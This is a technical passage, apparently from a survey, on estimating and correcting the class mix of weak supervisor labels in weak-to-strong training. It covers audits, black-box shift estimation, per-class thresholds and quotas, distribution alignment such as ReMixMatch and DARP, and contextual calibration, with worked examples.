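With 200 audited items from each group, the standard error is 0.020, the same as for a plain random audit of about 625 items. Like other corrections that use a random sample of true labels, this method doesn't assume anything about how the supervisor errs, though a poor supervisor's labels help less.

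A developer may prefer to keep auditing until the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow for this, because every extra look at the data is another chance to stop on a misleading result. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the audit stops. In a test on news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, the method combined labels from three cheap language models with human checks. It needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative.

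An audit needs true labels, which are hard to get in the situation that weak-to-strong experiments imitate. People may be able to label 400 items far more carefully than 10,000, but if their mistakes favour one class, the class counts will be biased, just as the supervisor's are.

### Correcting the weak-label share

Sometimes the developer can't audit the pool but has true labels for other items, such as an old test set. If the supervisor labels those items too, the developer can measure its error rates and use them to correct the class mix estimated from its labels for the pool.

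Let t be the fraction of yes items that the supervisor labels yes, and f the fraction of no items that it labels yes. If π is the true yes share, the share of all items labelled yes is

m_yes = π·t + (1 − π)·f

Solving for π gives

π = (m_yes − f)/(t − f)

In the example, t = 0.854 and f = 0.246, so π = (0.55 − 0.246)/(0.854 − 0.246) = 0.304/0.608 = 0.50.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It has become common in work where one language model judges another's answers. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it to correct its judge's counts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it because the raw share can be far off. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, the raw share of correct answers would be 30% even if every answer were wrong.

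Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes and call it black-box shift estimation. They put the error rates in a matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the fraction of class-j items that the supervisor labels i. If m is the list of weak-label shares and π the list of true shares, then m = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹m. The method has three requirements:

- Only the class mix differs between the pool and the set with true labels (label shift).
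- Every class in the pool also appears in the set with true labels.
- The matrix C has an inverse, which means that the supervisor's labels separate the classes at least a little.

If the supervisor never uses one of the labels, as with the Llama model that never answered "contradiction", C has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the supervisor's probabilities instead of its hard labels, or merging the classes it confuses. Their algorithm also skips the correction when C is close to having no inverse, and sets negative estimates to zero. The supervisor must not have trained on any items in the pool or in the set with true labels.

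When the samples are independent, the squared standard error of the two-class estimate is approximately

[m_yes(1 − m_yes)/N + π²·t(1 − t)/n_yes + (1 − π)²·f(1 − f)/n_no] / (t − f)²

where N is the size of the pool, and n_yes and n_no are the numbers of yes and no items with true labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's large-sample distribution. With 200 items of each class, the standard error in the example is 0.033.

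With 400 true labels, the correction has a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.025 for a plain random audit of the pool and 0.020 for an audit split by weak label. If the supervisor were more than about 85% accurate on both classes, the correction would be more precise than the plain audit, but never more precise than the split audit. The correction is worth using when the labelled set has a different class mix from the pool, such as a test set balanced by hand to be half yes, because counting the labels in that set would give the wrong answer.

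The main risk is that the supervisor's error rates on the pool differ from those on the test set. Suppose the pool's no items are harder, so that the supervisor labels 29.6% of them yes instead of 24.6%. The estimate for a pool that is half yes then rises from 50% to 54%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the effect of this mismatch is proportional to 1/(t − f). With t − f = 0.2, the same 5-point change would move the estimate by 12.5 points.

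### Estimating the mix from soft labels

Black-box shift estimation with hard labels treats a yes at 0.55 and a yes at 0.99 as the same evidence. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) introduced an iterative method that uses the difference in confidence, for classifiers whose training data has a different class mix from the data they are used on. The method also applies to weak labels.

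1. Take s_k, the share of class k in the supervisor's training data, as the first estimate of π_k.
2. For each item in the pool, multiply the supervisor's probability for each class by π_k/s_k, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
3. Average the new probabilities over the pool. The averages are the next estimates of π_k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the supervisor's original probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

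Suppose a supervisor trained on equal shares of yes and no items labels a pool that is 90% yes, with the same error rates as in the example. It labels 79.3% of the items yes. Suppose its probabilities of yes are calibrated for its training mix but take only two values, 77.6% for items it labels yes and 16.2% for items it labels no. The estimates start as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
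|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated yes share | 50% | 65% | 74% | 79% | 83% | 85% |

They keep rising toward 90%, which is also what black-box shift estimation gives. The two agree because, as Garg and colleagues show, black-box shift estimation is roughly the iterative method with probabilities that depend only on the hard label. More finely graded probabilities carry more information, and in the paper's experiments on artificial data and images, using them made the mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower.

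The iterative method relies on the same label-shift assumption, so it should run on the whole pool rather than the retained set, whose items the filter selected by content. The method also needs good calibration. If the supervisor in the 10,000-item example reported 0.9 for every yes label and 0.1 for every no label, the estimate for the half-yes pool would be 56%.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, made the method more robust. They first recalibrate the probabilities on held-out true labels, with a separate adjustment for each class. They then set s_k to the average recalibrated probability on the held-out items instead of the share of true labels. If the pool has the same mix as the held-out items, the estimate then stays at s_k. With the 0.9 and 0.1 above, both would be 54%, and the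 developer would correctly conclude that the mix is the same. Alexandari and colleagues also prove that the quantity the method maximizes is concave, so the method can't get stuck at a poor local answer, which Saerens and colleagues had left open as a possibility.

The evidence is mixed when there are many classes. Alexandari and colleagues got the best results with the iterative method on image datasets, including one with 100 classes. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (*A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, 2020) ran large experiments on text and found that the method helped only with very few classes and a calibrated classifier. Otherwise, the method often failed to converge and made the estimates worse. Differences in calibration may explain part of the disagreement. The iterative method is a good choice for a yes/no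 task with a recalibrated supervisor and no way to audit the pool. Black-box shift estimation is safer with many classes or doubtful calibration, since it needs only error rates.

### What a wrong target costs

If a developer assumed equal class shares for a pool of 9,000 yes items and 1,000 no items, and labeled all 10,000 to match, at least 4,000 of the 5,000 no labels would be false.

Confidence filtering doesn't remove the problem. At the running example's error rates, the supervisor would label 2,068 of these items no, and only 754 of those labels (36%) would be right. If the filter accepted right and wrong labels of each class at the same rates as in the example, a threshold of 0.9 would keep 5,412 yes labels and 252 no labels, and 68% of those no labels would be right. A developer who lowered the threshold for no to balance the classes would end up accepting all 2,068 no labels, nearly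 two thirds of them wrong, and would still have far fewer no labels than yes labels. Keeping only 252 yes labels to match the 252 no labels avoids new errors but discards 95% of the confident yes labels.

A wrong target can also do harm even when every label is correct, by skewing the student's estimate of how common each class is. Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on equal shares of two classes, then tested them on medical data where one class made up 20%. The table compares their accuracy before and after correcting the outputs with the true class shares.

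| Data set | Equal shares assumed | True shares |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 78.3% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The wrong mix lowered performance by about 11 points on the two harder tasks and about 1 point on breast cancer, where the classifier was already right far more often. Like the skew itself, a wrong target changes the answer only on doubtful items. *Decouple then Converge* (2024) gives a general condition: when a developer fully corrects a classifier's scores for the class mix, an error in the estimated mix can't change an answer if the winning class leads by more than twice the largest error in the logarithm of any class's share.

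The same error in percentage points does more damage to a rare class because logarithms measure ratios. If the true yes share is 50% and the target is 53%, a student that learns the target mix will wrongly answer yes to items whose true probability of yes is between 47% and 50%. If the true share is 2% and the target is 5%, it will wrongly answer yes to items between 28% and 50%. A 400-item random audit is therefore precise enough for a balanced pool, but a pool with a 2% class needs extra checks on the items most likely to belong to that class, with each audited item weighted to account for its chance of being sampled.

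## Separate thresholds or quotas for each class

A developer who has chosen a target class mix can reach it most directly by changing which labels the filter keeps. With a single threshold, the mix depends on the acceptance rate of each class. The developer can instead set a threshold τ_k for each class k, or give each class a quota n_k and keep its n_k most confident labels.

### A quota is a threshold

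A quota for class k keeps the n_k most confident of the class's N·m_k weak labels. A threshold τ_k equal to the lowest confidence among these n_k labels keeps the same ones, provided no two labels have the same confidence. The acceptance rate is a_k = n_k/(N·m_k), and τ_k is the 1 − a_k quantile of the class's confidences, meaning that a fraction 1 − a_k of them fall below it.

When a student relabels the pool for another round of training, the confidences change. With fixed thresholds τ_k, the class mix can then change too, whereas with quotas the mix stays constant and the minimum confidence changes instead. In the earlier three-round example, a single threshold tripled the odds of yes each round. Equal quotas would have kept the odds at 1 to 1, but they would not have corrected wrong labels.

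*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang et al.) describes a stratified rule that keeps the top β·π_k·N labels of class k, where β is the fraction of the pool to keep and π_k is the class's target share. The βN retained labels then match the target mix exactly. The rule needs an estimate of π_k, such as one from an audit, and enough weak labels of every class to fill its quota. β therefore can't exceed the smallest value of m_k/π_k, where m_k is class k's share of the weak labels. In the 10,000-item example that limit is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If a class makes up 2% of the pool but only 0.5% of the weak labels, the limit is 0.25, and a class that never appears in the weak labels can't fill any quota.

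Lang and colleagues did not test the stratified rule, but their experiments with one ranking for all classes offer some guidance on β. When they had no validation data, β = 0.6 gave the best median gain, 1.7 points of accuracy. Choosing β with 100 random examples that had true labels worked about as well as using the full validation sets, which averaged over 2,500 examples.

### The example with 2,100 labels from each class

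The single threshold of 0.9 kept 4,200 of the 10,000 labels, 3,300 yes and 900 no. To keep the same number with equal shares, the developer sets β to 0.42 and takes 0.42 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 2,100 labels from each class. This raises the yes threshold above 0.9 and lowers the no threshold below it.

Suppose the 2,100 most confident yes labels are 93% accurate and the 2,100 most confident no labels are 90% accurate. The third column of the table shows the result. The last column describes a different supervisor, whose less confident no labels are less accurate, so only 70% of its 2,100 most confident no labels are correct.

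| | One threshold of 0.9 | Quotas, no labels 90% right | Quotas, no labels 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes labels kept | 3,300 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| No labels kept | 900 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Accuracy of yes labels | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Accuracy of no labels | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of all retained labels | 91.1% | 91.5% | 81.5% |
| Share whose true answer is yes | 71.8% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| Bound, counting only the rarer class | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
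| Bound, averaging the two classes | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.035 |

With the first supervisor, the quotas replace 1,200 yes labels that are about 85% right with 1,200 no labels that are about 86% right. Accuracy barely changes, but the bound from Lang and colleagues' theorem falls by a third. The extra no labels account for nearly all of that drop. If the developer had balanced the set by cutting the yes labels to 900, the rarer class would still have had 900 labels and the bound would have stayed close to 0.039.

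With the second supervisor, the swap lowers accuracy by almost 10 points, because only about half of the 1,200 added "no" labels are right. In the resulting set, 61.5% of the items are truly "yes", because 630 "yes" items are labeled "no". Checking only the label counts would miss this, because they are balanced.

Under the version of the bound that counts only the rarer class, the second supervisor's quotas are still worthwhile if at least 38% of the added no labels are right, which is an implausibly low minimum. Under the averaged version, the minimum is 69%. The running example meets both, since 81% of all the no labels below the threshold are right.

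Both versions are probably too lenient, because the theorem assumes that a label's chance of being wrong does not depend on the student's input. *From Theory to Decision Rule* tested the effect of breaking this assumption on tissue images. It trained students on 50,000 weak labels, 27.2% of them wrong, plus a few expert labels, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a student ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. AUC was between 0.94 and 0.96 when the errors were random flips, but about 0.85 when they were the supervisor's own errors, because the supervisor makes the same mistake on similar images and the student learns it as a pattern. The "no" labels that a lower threshold admits are likely to contain the supervisor's own errors.

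Quotas also change which items represent each class. A higher yes threshold leaves only the easiest yes items, while a lower no threshold brings in more varied no items. In the claim-checking task described earlier, the lower no threshold might restore some claims that the passage never mentions.

### When many labels share the same confidence

A quota matches a threshold exactly only if no confidences tie. He, Yang and Qi (2021), in *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, encountered this problem with street scenes, where a model assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, pole or truck. The model trained on one eighth of the images with true labels, labelled the rest, and trained again on its own confident labels. They set a quota for each class to match its share of the pixels with true labels.

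A threshold could hit the quota for poles. But 81.3% of the road pixels had a confidence of exactly 1, so any threshold that kept some of those pixels kept them all. If the quota were a fifth of the road pixels, the threshold would be 1 and would keep about four times the quota.

Distribution alignment and random sampling (DARS) first applies the class thresholds, then randomly drops labels from any class that is over its quota. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class mix of the retained labels and the true mix (zero when the two are the same) was 0.0491 with a single threshold, 0.0357 after recalibrating the confidences, and 0.0005 with DARS.

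They compared DARS with class-balanced self-training, which, for each class, keeps the same fraction of the pixels that the model assigns to it, much as Burns and colleagues did with weak labels. The table gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the model's region for a class and the true region, divided by the number in at least one of them. The average counts all 19 classes equally.

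| Method | Average, one round | Rarer classes, one round | Trains, one round | Average, two rounds | Trains, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 60.75 | 47.2 | 33.0 | – | – |
| One threshold | 65.70 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 66.59 | 47.3 |
| Same fraction of each class | 66.29 | 55.0 | 35.5 | 67.20 | 24.2 |
| DARS | 68.01 | 57.9 | 44.3 | 69.64 | 48.7 |

Most of the first-round gain came from training on the model's own labels, which added 4.95 points with a single threshold. DARS added a further 2.31. Keeping the same fraction of each class was only 0.59 points better than a single threshold. He and colleagues argue that keeping equal fractions inherits whatever bias the predictions already have. In the running example, it would leave the mix at 55% yes. After two rounds, this method scored 24.2 on trains, well below a model that never used the unlabelled images.

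Ties are likely in weak-to-strong training too, especially when confidence is measured by agreement among a few repeated answers. Suppose all five answers agree for 3,000 yes labels, and the quota is 2,100. Choosing 2,100 of them at random gives the intended class balance, but the chosen labels are no more accurate on average than the full 3,000. A developer who can read the supervisor's log-odds may avoid some ties, because two probabilities that both round to 1 can have different log-odds.

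### Setting thresholds from class shares

Sorting the whole pool works when the supervisor's labels are final. When a model relabels data at every training step, a rule that adjusts the thresholds gradually is easier to apply. Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2022), in *Barely-Supervised Learning*, use

τ_k ← τ_k + ε·sign(p_k − π_k)

where p_k is a running estimate of the share that the model confidently labels k, and ε is 0.001. The threshold falls for a class that gets fewer labels than expected and rises for one that gets more. If the developer measures p_k among the retained labels of the running example, yes is at 78.6% against a target of 50%, so the yes threshold rises and the no threshold falls until the shares match. The rule therefore ends up close to the quotas without any sorting.

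On photographs of ten kinds of object, with 40 labelled images in total, this rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average. The gains were smaller with 250 labelled images. The result is at most suggestive, because accuracy without the rule varied by about 5 points between runs. Lucas and colleagues also knew the target, because they drew equal numbers of labelled images from each class.

Xie and colleagues work with photographs that can contain several kinds of object, so they treat each class as a separate yes/no question with two cut-offs on its probability. Photographs above the upper cut-off are labelled yes, and those below the lower cut-off are labelled no. They choose the cut-offs so that the share of each answer matches its share in the labelled data, and they can then keep only the most confident part of each group. In the running example, keeping 42% of each group selects the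 2,100 items with the highest probability of yes and the 2,100 with the lowest, as the quotas do. If the developer kept everything, half the pool would be labelled yes, and 500 items that the supervisor had labelled yes would be relabelled no.

Some methods for images compute thresholds from only part of the pool. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Multiple Domain Discriminators and Adaptive Self-Training* (2020) recalculates the threshold for each class from the current batch of images. *Hard-aware Instance Adaptive Self-training for Unsupervised Cross-domain Semantic Segmentation* (2023) ranks confidences within each image and combines the result with thresholds from earlier images, on the grounds that one threshold per class can still miss classes with low probabilities. *Learning from Scale-Invariant Examples for Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) applies quotas to whole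 images, ranking them separately by confidence on each class, because ranking by overall confidence favours images full of large, common classes. A weak supervisor's labels don't change during training, so a developer can rank the whole pool at once and avoid the noise of estimating a quantile from a few labels.

### Setting thresholds from measured precision

A developer with some true labels can choose each threshold by checking how accurate the labels above it are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreshGuide*, do this for a model that marks organs in abdominal scans. For each organ, they sort the model's labels on scans with known answers by confidence and calculate two quantities for the top n labels. Precision P is the share of those n that are right. Coverage C is the number of right labels among them divided by all the labels the model gave that class. They choose the n with the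 highest value of

F_β = (1 + β²)·P·C / (β²·P + C)

Here β is a weight, unrelated to the fraction that Lang and colleagues call β. The smaller the weight, the more precision matters. In the running example, the choice of β makes a large difference for the "no" labels.

| No labels kept | Precision | Coverage | F, β = 1 | F, β = 0.2 | F, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 95% | 19% | 0.32 | 0.82 | **0.91** |
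| 2,100 | 90% | 42% | 0.57 | **0.86** | 0.89 |
| 4,500 | 84% | 84% | **0.84** | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With β = 1 the rule keeps every "no" label, with β = 0.2 it keeps 2,100, and with β = 0.1 it keeps only the 900 that passed the original threshold. Precision at each confidence level can be measured from the labelled data, but the threshold still depends on the choice of β.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate β separately for each organ as exp(−δ)/(1 − log μ), where δ is the organ's error rate and μ is its share of all organ labels. An organ with 30% of the labels and a 10% error rate gets β = 0.41. An organ with 2% of the labels and the same error rate gets 0.18, so its threshold favours precision more strongly. A higher error rate has the same effect.

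They tested each part of the method with 80 labelled and 1,200 unlabelled scans, using the Dice score, an overlap measure similar to IoU. A fixed threshold of 0.95 for all organs scored 82.63, and a single threshold chosen from the labelled scans scored 83.40. Separate thresholds for each organ scored 83.53, a further gain of only 0.13 points, which is about as much as the full method's score varied between runs. Choosing the threshold from the labelled scans therefore helped far more than setting it separately for each organ. Making β depend on the organ's size and error rate, and smoothing the thresholds over time, brought the score to 84.01. Hard organs gained more from the full method, which scored about 70% on each of the two adrenal glands, compared with 65% to 66% for a standard method with a fixed threshold.

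### Combining difficulty and over-prediction

Guo, Huang and Li (2026), in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, argue that a model's own confidence can't show whether it has learned a class well or merely predicts it too often. They use two signals from labelled data:

τ_k = τ_0 − λ_D·(1 − A_k) + λ_B·(m_k/π_k − 1)

A_k is the model's accuracy on class k in the labelled data, m_k is the share of its predictions on unlabelled data that are class k, and π_k is the class's share of the labelled data. The threshold falls for classes that the model predicts less accurately and rises for classes that it over-predicts. The method uses λ_D = 0.1 and λ_B = 0.05.

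In the running example, the supervisor labels 85.4% of the yes items and 75.4% of the no items correctly, and it gives 55% of all items the label yes. Starting from τ_0 = 0.9, the formula sets thresholds of 0.89 for yes and 0.87 for no. Both signals slightly favour the no labels. The second signal compares the mix before filtering with the true mix, so it reflects the supervisor's 55% yes share but not the increase to 78.6% that the filter causes. A developer would probably need much larger weights, or a signal based on the retained mix, to correct a skew like this one.

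They tested the formula on underwater sonar images with 2% of the data labelled. The table shows the results for rare classes.

| Thresholds | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 62.5% | 77.6% | 50.0 |
| Adjusted for difficulty | 77.1% | 79.2% | 62.6 |
| Adjusted for over-prediction | 76.3% | 79.7% | 62.0 |
| Adjusted for both | 86.4% | 84.0% | 73.9 |

Recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the model finds. Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone because they lowered the thresholds of partly different classes. With both signals, the share of labels the filter discarded fell from 17.8% to 10.4% for rare classes and rose from 9.5% to 10.4% for common ones. The IoU of common classes still rose from 72.8 to 75.4.

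Precision rose along with recall, which filtering a fixed set of labels once can't be expected to achieve. If confidence ranks those labels correctly, lowering the threshold always admits less accurate ones. Here the model kept producing new labels during training, so the extra examples of rare classes made it better at recognising them and its later labels improved. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor and its labels are fixed, so gains from a self-labelling model are likely to overstate what the same thresholds would do for a strong student.

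### An asymmetric filter on tissue images

*From Theory to Decision Rule* filtered tissue images using a different threshold for each class. An image was labelled diseased if the supervisor's probability of disease was at least 0.70, and healthy if it was at most 0.03, so a healthy label needed a confidence of at least 0.97. The filter kept about 51% of the pool and raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%.

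In log-odds, the asymmetric cut-offs are 0.85 and −3.48, with a midpoint of −1.31. Adding 1.31 to every item's log-odds would move the cut-offs to 2.16 and −2.16, which correspond to a confidence of 0.90 in either class. The filter is therefore equivalent to correcting a constant lean toward healthy and then applying an ordinary threshold of 0.9. It is unclear whether the supervisor really leaned that way, because the researchers don't explain how they chose the cut-offs or give the class mix of the retained labels.

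The filter's effect on the student depended on how many expert labels were also used in training. With 20 or fewer, filtering lowered AUC by 0.005 to 0.007, because the quantity of weak labels mattered more than their accuracy. With 50 or more, it raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. With 100, a student trained on expert labels alone had an AUC of 0.868, against 0.851 with 50,000 unfiltered weak labels added, a gap that filtering could roughly close. With 500, the AUCs were 0.922 and 0.844, and filtering could not close the gap. The filter was therefore useful only with around 50 to 100 expert labels.

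Weak-to-strong training, in which the student has no true labels, is closest to the low end of that range, where the filter did slight harm. The comparison is loose because these students were much smaller than the model that supervised them. In addition, AUC depends only on how the student ranks the images, so a constant lean toward one class wouldn't lower it. The experiment could therefore measure the benefit of cleaner labels but not the main harm of a skewed class mix.

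### Whether to lower or raise the threshold for a neglected class

Methods differ in how they set the threshold for a class that rarely passes the filter. *Threshold-adaptive Unsupervised Focal Loss for Domain Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives less confident classes lower thresholds, as do Lucas and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, out of concern that a class with no training examples never improves. *CAFS* (2023), another method for labelling pixels, instead sets each class's threshold from its precision on validation images, to keep the labels accurate. The error term that Liu, Wang and colleagues use also raises the threshold for a class with many wrong labels. A class can be both rare in the retained set and often wrongly labelled, in which case the first approach would lower its threshold and the second would raise it.

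Whether to lower a class's threshold depends on why the class has low confidence. In the running example, it makes sense to lower the threshold for "no" because most of the discarded "no" labels are right. In the sky photographs, when only 1% of the images had labels, there was a reason not to lower it for mixed cloud, since most of that class's weak labels were wrong even above the threshold.

For some classes no threshold helps. *From Theory to Decision Rule* also used a supervisor that scored chest X-rays only as normal or abnormal, and trained students to recognise 15 labels from that one score. The weak labels raised AUC by up to 0.22 for consolidation, a filling of the lungs with fluid or other material. For "no finding", the label of more than half the X-rays, the score tended to be higher when the label was absent, and students trained mostly on weak labels had an AUC of 0.28, far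 worse than guessing. A quota that reserved more room for "no finding" would have added more misleading labels.

A small audit can settle whether a particular class should have a higher or lower threshold. It should cover the labels between the current threshold and the proposed one, which are the 1,200 added "no" labels in the running example. If a developer checks 200 of them and finds 86% right, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so their accuracy is well above the 69% required by the stricter version of the bound. If about half are right, as with the second supervisor, the developer should keep the higher threshold and correct the class mix some other way. Auditing the whole class would be less useful because it would mix these labels with the 900 that already pass and the 2,400 that neither threshold would keep.

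## Shifting weak labels toward a target mix (distribution alignment)

Distribution alignment adjusts the supervisor's probabilities so that their average moves toward a target class mix. Quotas and per-class thresholds change only which labels the student trains on. After alignment, a developer can filter the adjusted labels or train on all of them.

### The alignment rule

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, gave the method its usual form. For each item, multiply the probability of each class by the target share over the average predicted share, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

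q̃_k = q_k·(π_k/q̄_k) / Σ_j q_j·(π_j/q̄_j)

Here q_k is the model's probability for class k, q̄_k is the average of that probability over all items, and π_k is the target share.

Suppose the supervisor's average prediction is 55% yes and 45% no, and the target is an equal split. For a yes label with a confidence of 0.90, the yes probability becomes 0.90 × 0.50/0.55 = 0.818 and the no probability becomes 0.10 × 0.50/0.45 = 0.111. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the confidence is 0.88, so the label fails a threshold of 0.9. A no label with a confidence of 0.881 rises to just above 0.9 and passes.

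With two classes, the rule multiplies every item's odds of yes by the same number, here 0.82. Aligning and then filtering at 0.9 therefore keeps the same labels as filtering the original confidences with a threshold of 0.917 for yes and 0.880 for no. The average prediction determines both of these thresholds, so the developer doesn't choose them directly.

Berthelot and colleagues trace the idea to a 1992 paper that proposed maximizing the mutual information between a classifier's inputs and its predictions on unlabelled data. Mutual information equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of individual predictions, so it is high when each prediction is confident but the model predicts all classes equally often overall. Predicting classes equally often is the wrong goal for unbalanced data, so Berthelot and colleagues instead aim to match the class shares in the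 labelled examples. They compute q̄_k over the last 128 batches of unlabelled images.

Removing alignment from the full method raised the error rate from 5.94% to 7.28% on photographs of ten kinds of object with 250 labelled images. The comparison used a single split of the data, although the full method's error varied by only about 0.3 points between splits. The classes were balanced, so the target mix was correct. Alignment also kept the average prediction closer to the true mix throughout training.

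ReMixMatch has no confidence threshold. It aligns each label and then sharpens it by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which turns 0.88 into 0.98. A developer who copied both steps and then filtered at 0.9 would keep every label with an aligned confidence of 0.75 or more, a much looser filter than intended.

### Why the retained set can stay skewed

Alignment adjusts the average weak label over all items, but the class mix of the retained set depends only on the high-confidence items. Suppose the supervisor in the running example gives the yes probabilities in the third column below, which average exactly 55%.

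| Weak labels | Number | Supervisor's probability of yes | Aligned once | Aligned until the average is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, above the threshold | 3,300 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Yes, below the threshold | 2,200 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| No, below the threshold | 3,600 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| No, above the threshold | 900 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Average | 10,000 | 55% | 52.6% | 50% |

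Applying the rule once moves the average only about halfway to the target, because rescaling each item's probabilities undoes part of the shift. Repeating the rule on its own output brings the average to 50%. The filter still keeps the same 4,200 labels in all three cases, 78.6% of them yes, because the 3,600 doubtful no labels reach a confidence of only 0.85 and the 3,300 confident yes labels stay above 0.9.

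Real confidences vary more than these four values, so some labels near the threshold would cross it. But applying the shift once removes only yes labels between 0.90 and 0.917 and adds only no labels between 0.880 and 0.90. To balance the retained set, the developer would have to keep increasing the shift until equal numbers of each class passed, regardless of the effect on the average.

Aligning after filtering can't change which labels pass. In the example, the retained labels average 76% yes. Aligning them once toward an equal split lowers the confident yes labels from 0.96 to 0.88 and the average to 70%. No label flips, so a student trained on hard labels would see the same 3,300 yes and 900 no as before. Forcing the average of the soft labels down to 50% would lower the yes labels to 0.64, even though 90% of them are right. The student would then learn to be unsure about the supervisor's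 best yes labels. Aligning before filtering is better, but the developer still has to count the labels that pass.

### Assigning labels jointly

Applying the rule repeatedly to the whole pool is Sinkhorn's algorithm. It starts from a table of the supervisor's probabilities, with a row for each item and a column for each class, and rescales the columns and rows in turn. The result is the table closest to those probabilities in which each row sums to 1 and each column sums to the number of items that the target mix gives that class.

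This is a form of optimal transport, the problem of moving goods to destinations with fixed capacities at the lowest cost. The items are the goods, the classes are the destinations, and the cost of giving an item a label is the negative logarithm of the supervisor's probability for it. If each item must get one hard label, the solution for the running example is the same as with Xie and colleagues' cut-offs, which change the 500 least certain yes labels to no.

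A developer can also set the class totals for the retained set and leave the other items unassigned. With two classes and 2,100 items each, this gives the same set as the quotas in the previous section. With more classes, the results can differ, because a quota fills each class only with items that have it as their top class, whereas a joint assignment can give an item its second most likely class when the first is full. This can fill a class the supervisor rarely predicts, but some items then get labels to which the supervisor assigns lower probability.

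Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, developed a version called DARP that moves confident labels less than doubtful ones. It minimizes

Σ_i w_i · KL(new label of item i ‖ old label of item i)

subject to the class totals. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and w_i is 1 divided by the entropy of the old label. The effect is to shift each item's log-odds in proportion to its entropy. In the running example, a shift that brings the average to 50% would move the 0.70 yes labels to 0.58 but the 0.96 yes labels only to 0.95. This protects good labels, but it also means that DARP barely touches the labels that pass a confidence filter.

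DARP also sets some probabilities to zero before it starts. For each class, it keeps that class's probability only for the items where it is highest, up to twice the class's target total. Kim and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the unique solution, and ten iterations were enough in practice.

They tested DARP on the same ten-class photographs, with the largest class in the labelled data 100 times the size of the smallest. The unlabelled data had a different class mix, which they estimated from the model's error rates on labelled images, as in black-box shift estimation. The table gives balanced accuracy, and both alignment columns use ReMixMatch.

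| Class mix of the unlabelled images | Labelled images only | Aligned to the labelled mix | Aligned to the estimated mix | DARP, estimated mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 58.8% | 48.3% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| 50 to 1, same order of classes | 58.8% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| 100 to 1, reverse order | 58.8% | 49.0% | 75.3% | 80.1% |

The choice of target mattered far more than the method of reaching it. On balanced unlabelled data, replacing the wrong target with the estimated one added 36.7 points, and replacing the simple rule with DARP added another 4.7. With the wrong target, a model trained with the unlabelled images did worse than one trained on the labelled images alone.

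Kim and colleagues attribute DARP's advantage to matching the class totals exactly, which the simple rule can't guarantee. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact matching, because DARP also weights labels by certainty and removes small probabilities. When they left out the removal step, the adjusted labels stayed more biased toward the common classes.

DARP also helped FixMatch, which filters by a confidence threshold. Balanced accuracy rose from 68.9% to 85.4% with balanced unlabelled data and from 65.5% to 74.9% with the reversed mix. As with class thresholds, these gains come from a model that keeps relabelling its data, so they probably overstate the benefit to a strong student.

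### Removing a language model's preference for an answer

When the supervisor is a prompted language model, part of the skew may come from a constant preference for one answer word. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimate this preference by giving the model an input with no content. They showed GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

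The correction, contextual calibration, divides the model's probability for each answer by its probability for that answer on a content-free input. After the results are rescaled to sum to 1, a positive label at 0.90 becomes 0.85 and a negative label at 0.85 becomes 0.90. Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three such inputs, including an empty string. The correction is specific to one prompt, so these probabilities need to be measured again if the examples, their order or the wording changes.

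Contextual calibration uses no information about the pool, so it doesn't treat a real surplus of one class as bias. If 80% of the reviews really are positive, alignment to equal shares would lower the probability of correct positive labels, while contextual calibration would remove only the bias measured on the empty input. It assumes that a model with no information should give every answer the same probability.

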